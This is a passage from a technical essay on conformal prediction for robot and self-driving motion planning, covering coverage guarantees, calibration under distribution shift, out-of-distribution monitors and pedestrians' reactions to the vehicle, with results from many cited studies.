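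Marginal coverage is the average over all situations, here 95 per cent. Conditional coverage is the coverage within one kind of situation, here 100 per cent for the walkers and zero for the runners. Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose forecasts could be right for 95 per cent of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) uses the example of people crossing a street at night, some of them drunk. A program could reach 90 per cent coverage with bands that contain only the paths of the people who are easy to predict.

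The planner's own choices can lower coverage further. Suppose the car drives on only when the band leaves the road clear, which happens in 600 of the 1,000 crossings. If these include all 50 runners, because the forecasts wrongly showed them staying on the pavement, coverage when the car drives on is only 550 out of 600, or 92 per cent. *Predictive Semantic Safety* acknowledges both limits, since its guarantee is not specific to a particular scene or to the cases where the software has accepted an update.

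In recorded traffic, prediction errors can differ greatly between groups of vehicles. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* forecasts the positions of vehicles in nuScenes six seconds ahead, assuming that they keep their speed and heading. The radius needed to cover 90 per cent of vehicles was 20.2 metres for those driving straight and 29.7 metres for those turning. A radius calibrated only on vehicles driving straight covered 66.9 per cent of the turning ones. Calibrating on all vehicles together gave a radius of about 24 metres, which would cover between 67 and 90 per cent of the turning vehicles. A predictor that recognised turns would probably narrow the gap between the two groups.

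### Why no method can cover every situation

Without assumptions about how people behave, no method can usefully guarantee 95 per cent coverage in every individual situation, where a situation is everything the robot can measure before it makes a forecast. Vovk proved this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. Speeds and positions vary continuously, so no situation recurs exactly. A method that guarantees the coverage however people behave must draw bands of infinite expected size.

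To see why, suppose that a method meets the requirement with finite bands, and that one crossing in 100,000 falls in a very narrow range of situations, such as people approaching a certain kerb at almost exactly 1.35 metres per second. An archive of 1,000 recordings then has a 99 per cent chance of containing no such case. Imagine a second city that is identical, except that people in this narrow range could be anywhere within 1,000 kilometres two seconds later. The two cities' archives will almost always look the same, and the method will then draw the same finite bands in both. In the second city, those bands miss nearly everyone in the narrow range, which contradicts the guarantee.

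The problem remains even though real people cannot move that far. Vovk also proved a version for a finite list of possible outcomes, in which the prediction set must include each outcome with probability at least 1 − δ. If the map is a grid, the band must therefore nearly always include each cell the pedestrian could reach. The band then becomes a reachable set, and the recordings no longer help to shrink it. The program that draws a disc around the whole city nine times out of ten meets the requirement for δ = 0.1, and the theorem allows little improvement on it.

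The result rules out a guarantee without assumptions, but a method can still perform well in practice if similar situations lead to similar errors, because it can learn from neighbouring cases. Lei and Wasserman show that, under this assumption, the coverage of their bands approaches the target in every situation as the data grow. The assumption is plausible for pedestrians most of the time, but it may fail when a small difference changes what someone does, such as whether a bus across the road is closing its doors.

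A weaker requirement is to cover every group that makes up at least a share g of all cases. The probability of a miss within such a group is at most the overall miss probability divided by g:

P(miss | group) ≤ δ/g.

For the runners, who make up 5 per cent of crossings, a 95 per cent band only limits the failure probability to 0.05/0.05 = 1, which is no guarantee. Guaranteeing them 95 per cent coverage in this way requires an overall failure probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that has to protect every possible group of that size can produce substantially smaller bands on average. To get smaller bands, the designer has to specify the groups in advance.

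### Separate bands for separate groups

The engineer could, for example, give runners their own band. In Mondrian conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe in their textbook, the engineer sorts the calibration cases into groups and ranks the errors within each one. A new pedestrian gets the radius for their group. If all the cases are exchangeable, the cases within each group are too, so the ranking proof applies to each group separately.

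Vovk tested this on a spam filter with an error target of 5 per cent. A single calibration gave error rates of 9.1 per cent for spam and 3.6 per cent for genuine email. Separate calibrations for spam and genuine email gave rates of 5.2 and 5.1 per cent.

In traffic, the robot usually has to put a person in a group before it knows what that person will do, so the guarantee applies to the groups the software assigns. If the software labels half the people who will run as ordinary walkers, the walkers' band can miss all of those runners.

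In Mondrian calibration, the group can also depend on the outcome. The software can then check each position on the road against the errors recorded for runners, and each position on the pavement against those for walkers. This guarantees coverage for runners even if nobody can recognise them in advance. But the band for every pedestrian near the kerb then extends into the road as far as the runners' errors require, so the car would have to slow down or stop for all of them.

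Each group also needs enough data. With δ = 0.05, the 50 runners exceed the minimum of 19. But if the cases are independent, the resulting band still has a 28 per cent chance of covering less than 95 per cent of future runners, and a 3 per cent chance of covering less than 90 per cent. If the engineer also splits δ over 20 time steps, the minimum rises to 399 runners, which would take about 8,000 crossings to collect. Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100 cases. Describing each crossing by five features, each divided into four ranges, creates 1,024 groups. At 100 cases per group, the engineer needs more than 100,000 recordings, even if the cases are spread evenly.

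This shortage appears in published studies. Chen and colleagues calibrated their 17 driving manoeuvres on 23,919 highway trajectories, an average of about 1,400 each, but some manoeuvres were rare. They found that performance depended heavily on the mix of data and was best when every category had enough cases. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates separately for each class of object that a driving system detects. Some classes had fewer than the recommended 1,000 or so cases, which may partly explain why the gains were moderate. Larger datasets ease the problem. In *CHOIR* (2026), which predicts how severe crash injuries will be, even the smallest calibration group had 2,787 records.

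Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, object that real pedestrian datasets are often too small to set aside calibration data. They instead train the predictor so that its ellipses contain the right share of true positions. This needs no separate calibration data, but it gives no finite-sample guarantee. The training also pools errors across all pedestrians at a given moment, so here too, ellipses that are too small for runners can be offset by ellipses that are too large for walkers.

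### Bands that adapt to the situation

A second remedy is to keep all the calibration data together and use the scaled score described earlier, which divides each error by an estimate of its likely size. This helps the runners only if the estimate reflects how much harder they are to predict. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025), a neural network sets the margin at each point of a robot's path from 20 features, including the path's curvature and the distance to the goal. The guarantee is still marginal, and training the network takes data too.

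A third option is to calibrate on recordings that resemble the current situation. Lei and Wasserman divide the range of situations into small cells and guarantee coverage within each cell. This is possible because a cell, unlike an exact situation, can occur repeatedly. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more flexible condition. The designer chooses a weighting function h, and the weighted misses must average out to the target:

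E[h(situation) × (1{agent inside band} − (1 − δ))] = 0,

where 1{…} is 1 if the agent is inside and 0 if not. If h is 1 for runners and 0 for everyone else, this is coverage for runners. A smooth h gives groups with soft edges. Similarity still has to come from somewhere in the archive, however. If nearly all the weight falls on 50 recordings, the radius is about as unreliable as one calculated from 50 cases.

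The number of features used to describe each situation also matters. Barber and colleagues show that with n recordings and at least 2n + 1 features, guaranteeing coverage in every neighbourhood of similar situations is no easier than guaranteeing it for every possible group. A camera image with a million pixels has a million features, so this result applies to any archive of fewer than about half a million images, unless the software first reduces each image to a few features.

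*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) does this for errors in predicting a robot's own motion instead of a pedestrian's. The simulated robot drives over normal and slippery ground, but its model of its own motion is right only for normal ground. The software compresses the camera's view of the ground to six numbers, sorts situations into groups with a decision tree and calibrates each group separately. The table gives the range of results over four maps, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Size is relative to the smallest region of the same kind that would reach the target.

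| Calibration | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Size, normal | Size, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| One factor for all situations | 100% | 62–72% | 41–53 | 0.7–0.9 |
| One factor per group | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.1 | 1.1–1.2 |

With a single factor, the regions on normal ground were more than 40 times larger than necessary, while those on slippery ground were still too small. Separate factors corrected both errors, even on maps that were not in the calibration data. The test conditions were favourable, because slippery ground was visible in the camera images, whereas a pedestrian's intention to run may not be visible. The test also used between 176,000 and 242,000 simulated movements per map. Marques and Berenson used 70 per cent of them to form the groups and required at least 300 in each, which left roughly 130 to calibrate each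 of the smallest groups.

A band large enough for the hard cases may leave the robot no room to move. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), the software clips the prediction regions so that the robot can navigate, which means 90 per cent coverage is no longer guaranteed. Clipping affects the largest regions, so it removes protection where the largest errors are expected.

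### How small the failure probability can be

Even with a single group, very small failure probabilities require a great deal of data. Since n must be at least 1/δ − 1, a failure rate of one in a million per trip requires at least 999,999 calibration trips. If the engineer splits δ over 20 time steps, the minimum rises to 19,999,999. The trips must also be exchangeable with future ones. Collecting 999,999 trips by filming a junction with 1,000 crossings a day would take almost three years, and the data would mostly show how people behave at that junction. A simulator can easily produce a million trips, but the guarantee would then apply only to simulated people.

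These minimums secure only the average over possible calibration samples. With 1,000 nuScenes trajectories and a 90 per cent target, *A Unified Perspective* found that only 55 per cent of calibration samples gave a radius that really covered 90 per cent of the remaining vehicles. To be confident about the particular sample in use, the engineer needs

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ β,

where β is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. For δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this gives 29 cases. For one in a million, it gives about three million. At that minimum, the radius is the largest error in three million trips, which may come from someone sprinting in an unexpected direction or from a tracking fault. The band could then be as large as a reachable set.

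Published experiments mostly use a δ of 5 or 10 per cent, but how many misses that allows depends on the unit it applies to. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) targets 95 per cent coverage at each half-second step and reports 96 to 98.5 per cent on nuScenes. An hour has 7,200 steps, so the target allows 360 misses an hour for a single agent.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put the number of police-reported crashes in 2023 at about six million, in roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or about one crash per half a million miles. A car moving at 13.8 metres per second covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so at the human rate about one such drive in two million would include a crash. A 5 per cent failure probability for the same drive is about 100,000 times higher.

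The band's miss rate and the human crash rate measure different things, because most misses do no harm. But comparing them shows how reliably the rest of the system must prevent misses from causing crashes. If the band missed in 5 per cent of these drives, no more than one miss in 100,000 could end in a crash without exceeding the human rate. The true allowance is smaller, because the human rate includes crashes that have nothing to do with a wrong forecast.

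### The band as one layer among several

Designers can reply that a band was never meant to prevent every crash alone. The robot also replans, an emergency brake can react to whatever the sensors detect, and people often get out of the way. The strength of this defence depends on how often the other layers fail when the band has already missed:

P(both fail) = P(band misses) × P(brake fails | band misses).

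If the failures are independent, the last term equals the brake's overall failure rate, and two mediocre layers can make a very safe system. For example, two layers that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million, and an engineer could test each layer with a few thousand cases.

The band and the brake are unlikely to fail independently when people run into the road. Suppose the brake fails in 0.1 per cent of ordinary crossings, but in 20 per cent of those where someone runs out, because there is so little time to stop. Its overall failure rate is then 1.1 per cent. If its failures were independent of the band's 5 per cent miss rate, both would fail in about one crossing in 1,800. But the band misses only the runners, so both fail in 20 per cent of that 5 per cent, which is 1 per cent of all crossings and 18 times as often. Layers that share a camera can also fail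 together because a person the camera misses gets neither a band nor a braking command.

The defence can work even if the two layers aren't fully independent, as long as the brake rarely fails in the cases that the band misses. That failure rate is hard to measure from ordinary driving. If the brake worked in all 50 cases with runners, the engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than 5.8 per cent of such cases. To show with the same confidence that both layers fail together less than once in a million crossings, the engineer would need about 150,000 misses without a brake failure. At a miss rate of 5 per cent, that takes about three million crossings, as many as certifying the band alone would take.

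Staged tests are a cheaper way to collect such cases. On a test track, engineers can send a dummy into the road thousands of times and measure how often the brake fails. The measured failure rate applies to real streets only if the staged runs resemble the situations in which the band misses there, including those nobody thought to stage.

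## When the world differs from the calibration data

A band calibrated on one group of pedestrians can fail on another. A company might record pedestrians in one city over a summer, then use its robot in another city, in a snowy winter or outside a school as children leave. Suppose snow doubled each of the 19 invented forecast errors used earlier. The 90 per cent radius of 1.15 metres would then contain only 13 of the 19 positions, or 68 per cent. The planner would still treat it as a 90 per cent band, because split conformal prediction does not check the radius against new errors.

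Even a small difference from the calibration data can increase forecast error. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) shifted the tracks in three collections of recorded traffic by about half a metre on average, keeping speeds and accelerations within the normal range. The average forecast error rose from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. They used a method from research on attacks against predictors, so ordinary variation of the same size may do less harm. They warn that such failures are often hard to notice, because the forecasts still look plausible and the predictor's own estimate of its uncertainty does not rise.

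If the mix of people is the only thing that has changed, an engineer can reweight the calibration data. Suppose children make up 5 per cent of the recordings but half of the people outside the school. Each child's error then counts ten times as much as before and each adult's about half as much. Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that reweighting works only if the engineer knows the new mix accurately and people of each kind behave as they did in the recordings. Snow violates the second condition because it changes how everybody moves.

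The shifts considered here come from outside the robot. The robot's own driving can also change how people behave, and *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous shift.

### Widening the band after a miss

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal prediction for cases where nobody knows how the data will change. The software replaces the fixed δ in the ranking rule with a working level δ(t), and updates it after every step:

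δ(t + 1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − miss(t)).

Here miss(t) is 1 if the agent was outside the band and 0 if not, and γ is the learning rate. A lower working level selects a higher-ranked error, so the band gets wider.

With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row lower it from 0.1 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. At zero or below, the band is infinite. With fewer than 99 stored errors, it is already infinite after the second miss. An infinite band can't miss, so the level then rises by 0.005 per step and takes eight steps to get back above zero. If the robot replans twice a second, it has no feasible plan for about four seconds.

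In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit and colleagues avoid infinite bands by capping the radius at the largest error that an obstacle's physical limits allow in one step. At its widest, the band is then a reachable set, so it depends on an assumption about how hard the obstacle can accelerate.

A smaller learning rate gives steadier bands that react more slowly. Gibbs and Candès used a rate of 0.005 to predict how much share prices would vary from day to day. At that rate, 23 misses in a row make the band infinite. The adaptive bands did well on all 12 stocks they tried. For Fannie Mae, bands with a fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed near 90 per cent coverage. But Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, and a robot may have only a few seconds to adapt to a pedestrian.

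Forecasts for several steps ahead add a further delay. The software can't score a ten-step forecast until ten steps have passed, so Dixit and colleagues update the ten-step band using the forecast made ten steps ago. If people suddenly start to behave differently, the bands for distant steps are the last to widen, and the guarantee covers only the one-step band.

Adaptive bands also need a steady supply of new prediction errors. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* therefore uses adaptive bands only in its local planner, which gets new sensor readings at every step.

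### What the long-run average guarantees

As with the calibrated decisions of Lekeufack and colleagues, the guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T steps,

δ(T + 1) = δ(1) + γ(δT − number of misses),

which rearranges to

share of misses = δ + (δ(1) − δ(T + 1))/(γT).

One miss lowers the level by less than γ, and once the level is at or below zero there can be no further miss. The level therefore never falls below −γ, and

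share of misses ≤ δ + (δ(1) + γ)/(γT).

This holds however people behave. With the numbers above and a starting level of 0.1, the last term is 3/T. After 1,000 steps, average coverage is at least 89.7 per cent. After 20 steps, the formula guarantees only 75 per cent, which allows up to five misses. The update rule actually limits misses to four, but three of them can come in a row at the start, just when conditions have changed. With Gibbs and Candès's learning rate of 0.005, the last term is 21/T, so the formula guarantees nothing for the first 23 steps. They argue that this bound can't be improved much unless the starting level is known to be good.

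*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, since coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A useless procedure can meet it, just as drawing a disc around the whole city nine times out of ten met the ordinary target. The "Trivial Predictor", a baseline in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), does so by outputting nine infinite sets and one empty set in every ten steps. A robot using it would have no route for nine steps and would ignore the pedestrian on the tenth. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that the right long-run average does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

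The adaptive update is much more sensible than that, but it has a milder form of the same problem. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that holding average coverage too close to its target makes coverage swing from step to step, even when people's behaviour has not changed. Suppose a band has exactly 90 per cent coverage at every step and its misses are independent. In 10,000 steps it will miss about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 30. The update with γ = 0.05 forces the total to stay within 19 of 1,000, but without the update the band's total would fall outside that range about half the time. After a lucky stretch, the update therefore has to narrow a good band until enough misses have occurred. Twenty hits in a row raise the working level from 0.1 to 0.2, so someone who has walked predictably for a while gets a band meant for only 80 per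 cent coverage.

Gui and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears, apart from constant factors, if the number of misses is allowed to differ from its target by an amount that grows at least as fast as √T. Their method uses the ordinary split conformal band and intervenes only when the count is about to leave the permitted range.

Long averages can also hide a short period of failure. If the forecasts are bad for 20 minutes outside a school, an eight-hour average will hardly change. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing the chosen radii with the best fixed radius in hindsight, over every interval of a given length. The comparison penalises bands that are too wide or too narrow, so alternating between infinite and empty sets scores badly. The paper's limit on the total shortfall grows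 roughly with the square root of the interval's length, so it is informative for 20 minutes of data but much less informative for the first second after a change.

### Adjusting the radius directly

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, borrow from the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or a speed steady. The proportional part changes the radius C itself instead of the working level:

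C(t + 1) = C(t) + η(miss(t) − δ).

With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5 metres, a miss increases the band's radius by 45 centimetres and a hit reduces it by 5. A few misses in a row no longer make the band infinite, so the planner is less likely to find every route blocked at once. However, the band may stay too narrow for longer. If errors can reach five metres and the radius starts at zero, the guarantee allows 13 misses in the first 20 steps. Twelve could actually occur, because the radius needs that many misses to pass five metres.

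The integral part adds a correction based on how far the running total of misses is above or below its target. The correction is small while this gap is small, and grows without limit as the gap approaches a threshold. This steadies the coverage and works without a limit on the size of the errors, but the band can again become infinitely wide.

The third part is a second model that forecasts the next error. The researchers tested it on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80 per cent. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the original bands missed in eight weeks out of ten, and the corrected bands missed in three. The second model had learned from similar errors in other states. A robot that passes a school every day could similarly learn that its forecasts get worse when school lets out, and widen its bands before the first miss, but it could not do this for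 its first snowfall.

Even with all three parts, the guarantee holds only on average over the long run. Without assumptions about the data, a guarantee for each step would again require infinitely wide bands.

### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues tested adaptive bands on a simulated drone that has to dodge a flying frisbee. The frisbee's starting position, speed and spin vary between throws. A linear predictor forecasts its curved flight, so the errors change along the way. The drone plans ten steps, or half a second, ahead. Its software runs the update with ten learning rates at once, from 0.0008 to 0.13, and gives more weight to those that have worked well so far.

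The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of two failure probabilities and compared three ways of allowing for forecast error. The Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, treats the error as Gaussian. The bootstrap method, from earlier work by some of the same researchers, estimates the spread of the errors by resampling past data.

| δ | Method | Runs with a feasible plan | Frisbee avoided, feasible runs only | Average closest distance |
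|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Adaptive bands | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| 0.025 | Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| 0.025 | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |
| 0.05 | Adaptive bands | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| 0.05 | Bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| 0.05 | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

The distances, presumably in metres, are between the centres of the drone and the frisbee. Dixit and colleagues emphasise that the adaptive bands let the drone avoid the frisbee with a much smaller detour, which is true of the runs in which it had a plan. Of all 1,000 runs at δ = 0.025, the drone had a plan and avoided the frisbee in about 831 with adaptive bands, compared with 971 with the Kalman filter. The success rates exclude the runs without a plan, though some of those may also have ended without a collision. The adaptive method had the most excluded runs, which probably include many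 of the hardest throws.

The researchers blame sudden changes in the size of the bands when the learning rate is too high. Their safety theorem assumes that a plan exists at every step, so it did not apply to the 16 to 19 per cent of runs in which no plan existed at some step. The same planner often got stuck in CoCoNav's crowd simulations. The frisbee study therefore shows that adaptive bands can be tight when they leave a route open, but it gives no reason to think they are safer than a Kalman filter.

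### Bands widened in advance

The engineer can also make the band wide enough from the start to cover any shift up to a stated size r. The extra width depends on how the engineer measures the shift. If the probability of any given range of errors may differ by at most r between the calibration data and the street, the engineer calibrates with δ − r to get a failure probability of at most δ. With the 19 invented errors, δ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the radius rises from 1.15 to 2.10 metres. If r is 0.1 or more, the radius is infinite.

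If instead every error may grow by at most r metres, the engineer adds r to the radius, so an allowance of 30 centimetres raises it from 1.15 to 1.45 metres. Snow might make everyone slightly harder to predict and a few people much harder. The engineer can allow for both effects with a measure called the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, under which a small share of the errors may change by any amount and the rest by a limited amount.

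If the stated r is correct, this method can guarantee a whole run, including its first steps, which adaptive bands cannot do. But an r large enough for every season and city could make the bands too wide to be useful. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to keep r small in *When Environments Shift* by first matching the calibration data to the current conditions. They train a diffusion model (the kind of neural network behind many image generators) to produce the forecast errors typical of each value of something the robot can measure, such as traffic density. The robot measures the current value, generates several hundred artificial errors for it and calibrates on those. Then r has to cover only the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones.

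They tested this in the ORCA pedestrian simulator with two agents in a two-lane corridor. In ten altered settings, the agents moved slightly faster and headed for different goals, and the robot used their average sideways speed to tell the settings apart. The target coverage was 90 per cent. Bands from the original calibration data led to frequent violations of the safety distance when the robot followed a single plan. Bands from artificial errors without the extra allowance also led to violations. With the allowance, coverage met the target in all ten settings, and the robot almost always kept the safety distance. Replanning prevented many violations even when the bands' coverage fell below the target.

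The method has to run while the robot is moving. With 500 to 1,000 artificial errors, each planning step took less than half a second to compute on an ordinary workstation. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough, but each step in their simulation lasted only an eighth of a second.

Knowing r is much harder, and Rahaman and colleagues say it is impossible without prior knowledge. They mention that an engineer can treat r as a tuning parameter, which gives a wider margin but no definite probability. Their other methods estimate r from data. If the engineer has a few trajectories from the new conditions, the software can compare their errors with the artificial ones. Otherwise, it uses data from the most similar conditions on record.

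Both estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where the robot most needs them. A few trajectories from a new city will probably not include its rarest behaviour, and an engineer with many trajectories could recalibrate on them instead. Borrowing from similar conditions assumes that the new ones resemble some already on record. In the test, the model had learned from five of the ten settings. Four of the other five lay between those settings, and one lay just outside their range. If a robot has no data from snow, the nearest conditions on record might be rain, and the rain data would not show how much worse the forecasts would be in snow. The method also can't detect a change that leaves the measured quantity the same, such as pedestrians keeping their usual sideways speed but stopping more suddenly.

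### Detecting an unfamiliar situation

A monitor avoids the need for a bound by looking for signs that the forecasts are no longer reliable, and can then hand control to a more cautious planner. Guo and Su (2025) argue in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that the monitor should check the forecasts as well as the camera images, because the planner acts on the forecasts.

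Large errors alone are a poor alarm signal because they also occur in normal traffic. Guo and Su (2026) found that errors alternate between a low and a high mode, switching fairly rarely on motorways and very frequently among crowds of pedestrians. Their monitor therefore measures how far the pattern in pairs of consecutive errors departs from normal, adds up these measurements, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only moderately.

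On artificially shifted traffic, the monitor reacted 15 to 35 per cent sooner than earlier methods with a similar rate of false alarms. But at a setting that caught 95 per cent of the shifted cases, it also flagged 24 per cent of normal cases on motorways, 31 per cent in mixed city traffic and 39 per cent in dense city traffic. If one case in 100 were unfamiliar, the monitor would produce about 30 false alarms for each correct one in mixed city traffic. It is also slow for an emergency, because it can score a forecast only once the real path is known and it evaluates errors in blocks of 50. nuScenes has two observations a second, so each block takes 25 seconds.

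Disagreement between predictors is a faster signal because it is available before anyone has moved. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) uses it in a planner called SODA-MPC. Ten small neural networks forecast a pedestrian's next position, and the nonconformity score is the spread of their forecasts in the direction where they disagree most. The planner raises an alarm when this score exceeds the 97th smallest of 100 calibration scores, which should happen about 4 per cent of the time in familiar situations. The car normally plans around the average forecast, without a prediction band, but during an alarm it ignores the forecasts and keeps clear of everywhere the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 metres per second.

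In the simulated test, a car starts at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. In 10 of each planner's 20 runs, the pedestrian follows a recorded path. In the other 10, which the researchers call "insurance fraud", the pedestrian walks normally for 1.3 seconds and then runs towards the car at top speed.

SODA-MPC had no collisions in the normal or fraud runs, and the car got past the pedestrian in 60 per cent of the normal runs. Without the monitor, it got past in 70 per cent of them, but it hit the pedestrian in the fraud scenario. The planner of Lindemann and colleagues, whose bands were calibrated on ordinary crossings, also hit the pedestrian in that scenario. A planner that always used reachable sets never hit anyone, but it consistently failed to reach its goal. Switching between controllers therefore avoided collisions in these runs while keeping most of the faster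 controller's speed. The evidence for safety is thin, however, because ten fraud runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 per cent.

The monitor raised a false alarm in 4.4 per cent of checks, close to the intended 4, and detected 91.3 per cent of the moments when the pedestrian was running at the car. Its 20 misses were the first two checks after the change in each of the ten runs. The car makes a check about every fifth of a second, so the alarm came roughly half a second late. At the car's starting speed, the gap between it and the runner would shrink by about seven metres in that time. The car still had room to react here, but it might not have if the pedestrian had changed course closer to it.

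Calibration controls only the rate of false alarms. There is no guarantee of how often the monitor will recognise an unfamiliar situation, because the calibration data contain none. The ten networks were trained on the same recordings, so in snow they could all make the same mistake and agree with one another. The test used one very obvious change of behaviour, and a subtler change might not make the networks disagree.

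Contreras and colleagues also applied the idea to Trajectron++, a larger predictor that outputs many possible paths, using recorded traffic from nuScenes. They flagged a pedestrian if the uncertainty passed the threshold at any moment. This caught 211 of the 230 pedestrians whose paths they had altered to head for the car, but also flagged 869 of the 6,230 normal ones, or 13.9 per cent. If false alarms were independent, a car with 20 normal pedestrians in view would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. It would spend much of its time avoiding reachable sets, which the researchers acknowledge may be too cautious for crowded places.

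## When people react to the robot

The second premise of the safety argument is that the robot's actions do not change how people move, but on a street they often do. A pedestrian may step out in front of a slow car and wait for a fast one, so a car that changes its speed also changes the paths it has to forecast. Unlike a shift caused by snow, this interaction-driven shift comes from the planner itself and can begin as soon as engineers start using a new band.

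A planner needs the prediction band's width to choose a plan, but the right width depends on how people respond to that plan. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

Suppose a predictor always forecasts that a pedestrian at a crossing will walk across. Engineers calibrate it with a car moving at 5 metres per second. Nearly everyone steps out as forecast, so the 90 per cent radius is half a metre. That leaves the planner room to pass behind the pedestrian at 10 metres per second. But at that speed people wait at the kerb, three metres short of the forecast and close to the car's new route. The engineers recalibrate and get a radius of three metres, which blocks the lane. The car slows to 5 metres per second, people step out again, and the band is six times as wide as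 it needs to be. The engineers recalibrate again, the radius returns to half a metre, and the cycle repeats.

If the predictor always forecast waiting instead, either radius could give good coverage. With the smaller radius, the car would drive fast, so people would wait as forecast. With the larger one, the car would slow down and people would step out, so the band would have to be that wide to cover them. Engineers could not choose between the two radii based on good coverage alone.

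### What recordings leave out

Recordings of people without a robot show only how they move around one another. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to the first simulation by Lindemann and colleagues, where the calibration crowds contained no robot. A larger archive of such recordings would give a more precise radius, but that radius would still describe only how people move when no robot is present.

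Recordings from the robot's own drives are more useful, but each shows the response to only one plan. If someone crossed in front of a car travelling at 5 metres per second, nobody knows what that person would have done if it had been travelling at 10. Prashar's master's thesis, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (2024), adds that current training data mostly show well-structured traffic with little interaction. Prashar's planner looks for agents whose movements depart from the training data and widens their bands by an estimate of how much the interaction has shifted the prediction errors. It can do this only once someone has started to react, so it responds late, as adaptive bands do.

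Engineers can also vary the car's speed while they collect data. In *SPARC*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated cars approaching a crosswalk at constant speeds drawn at random from 0 to 15 metres per second. Their simulated pedestrian crosses more slowly when the car is faster, and the predictor takes the state of both as input. Without a safety controller, the car collided in 11.2 per cent of trials. Planning around uncalibrated forecasts reduced the rate only to 10.8 per cent, while bands with δ = 0.15 reduced it to 1.6 per cent.

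The finished controller brakes, but none of the cars in the calibration data did. This matters less in the simulation, where the pedestrian's next move depends only on the current positions and speeds. Real pedestrians may step out because they see a car braking, so they may react differently to a car slowing to 5 metres per second than to one driving steadily at that speed.

### Simulating the reaction

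Huang and colleagues try to predict the reaction before the robot moves. Their software first makes a plan as if the forecasts were perfect. It then simulates the crowd several times with the robot following that plan, measures the forecast errors, sets the radii from them and plans again. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until the plan stops changing. A penalty for departing from the previous plan helps stop the plans from swinging back and forth.

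If the plan settles and clears all the bands, the robot keeps its distance from all N people over the next H steps with probability at least

1 − N × H × δ,

where δ is the failure probability of each disc. In their tests, with ten people, five steps and δ = 0.05, this is 1 − 2.5, which guarantees nothing. A 95 per cent guarantee would need a δ of 0.001.

The researchers compared the method with bands calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot. In 100 simulated runs with ten people, forecasts stayed inside the new method's simulated-reaction bands for all five steps 93 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for the bands calibrated in advance. Both exceeded the 75 per cent target. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 99 runs with the bands calibrated in advance, and in 96 to 99 runs with the new method, depending on its settings. Accounting for people's reactions improved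 coverage but did not reduce collisions.

The test also favoured the new method, because the ORCA pedestrian simulator controlled the crowd and the planner used the same simulator to predict how the crowd would react. Huang and colleagues attribute to this overlap the finding that one round of simulation worked about as well as ten, and they expect that real people would require more rounds. But extra rounds only make the plan consistent with the simulator. ORCA's simulated pedestrians always try to avoid a collision, so the planner can choose a band that is too narrow for a real pedestrian who is looking at a phone, and it cannot detect the error.

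### Recalibrating after each change

Binny and Dixit use the robot's own runs instead of a separate simulator. The robot drives with the current band while the software records how the others respond. The software then calculates a new radius from these recordings and moves most of the way towards it:

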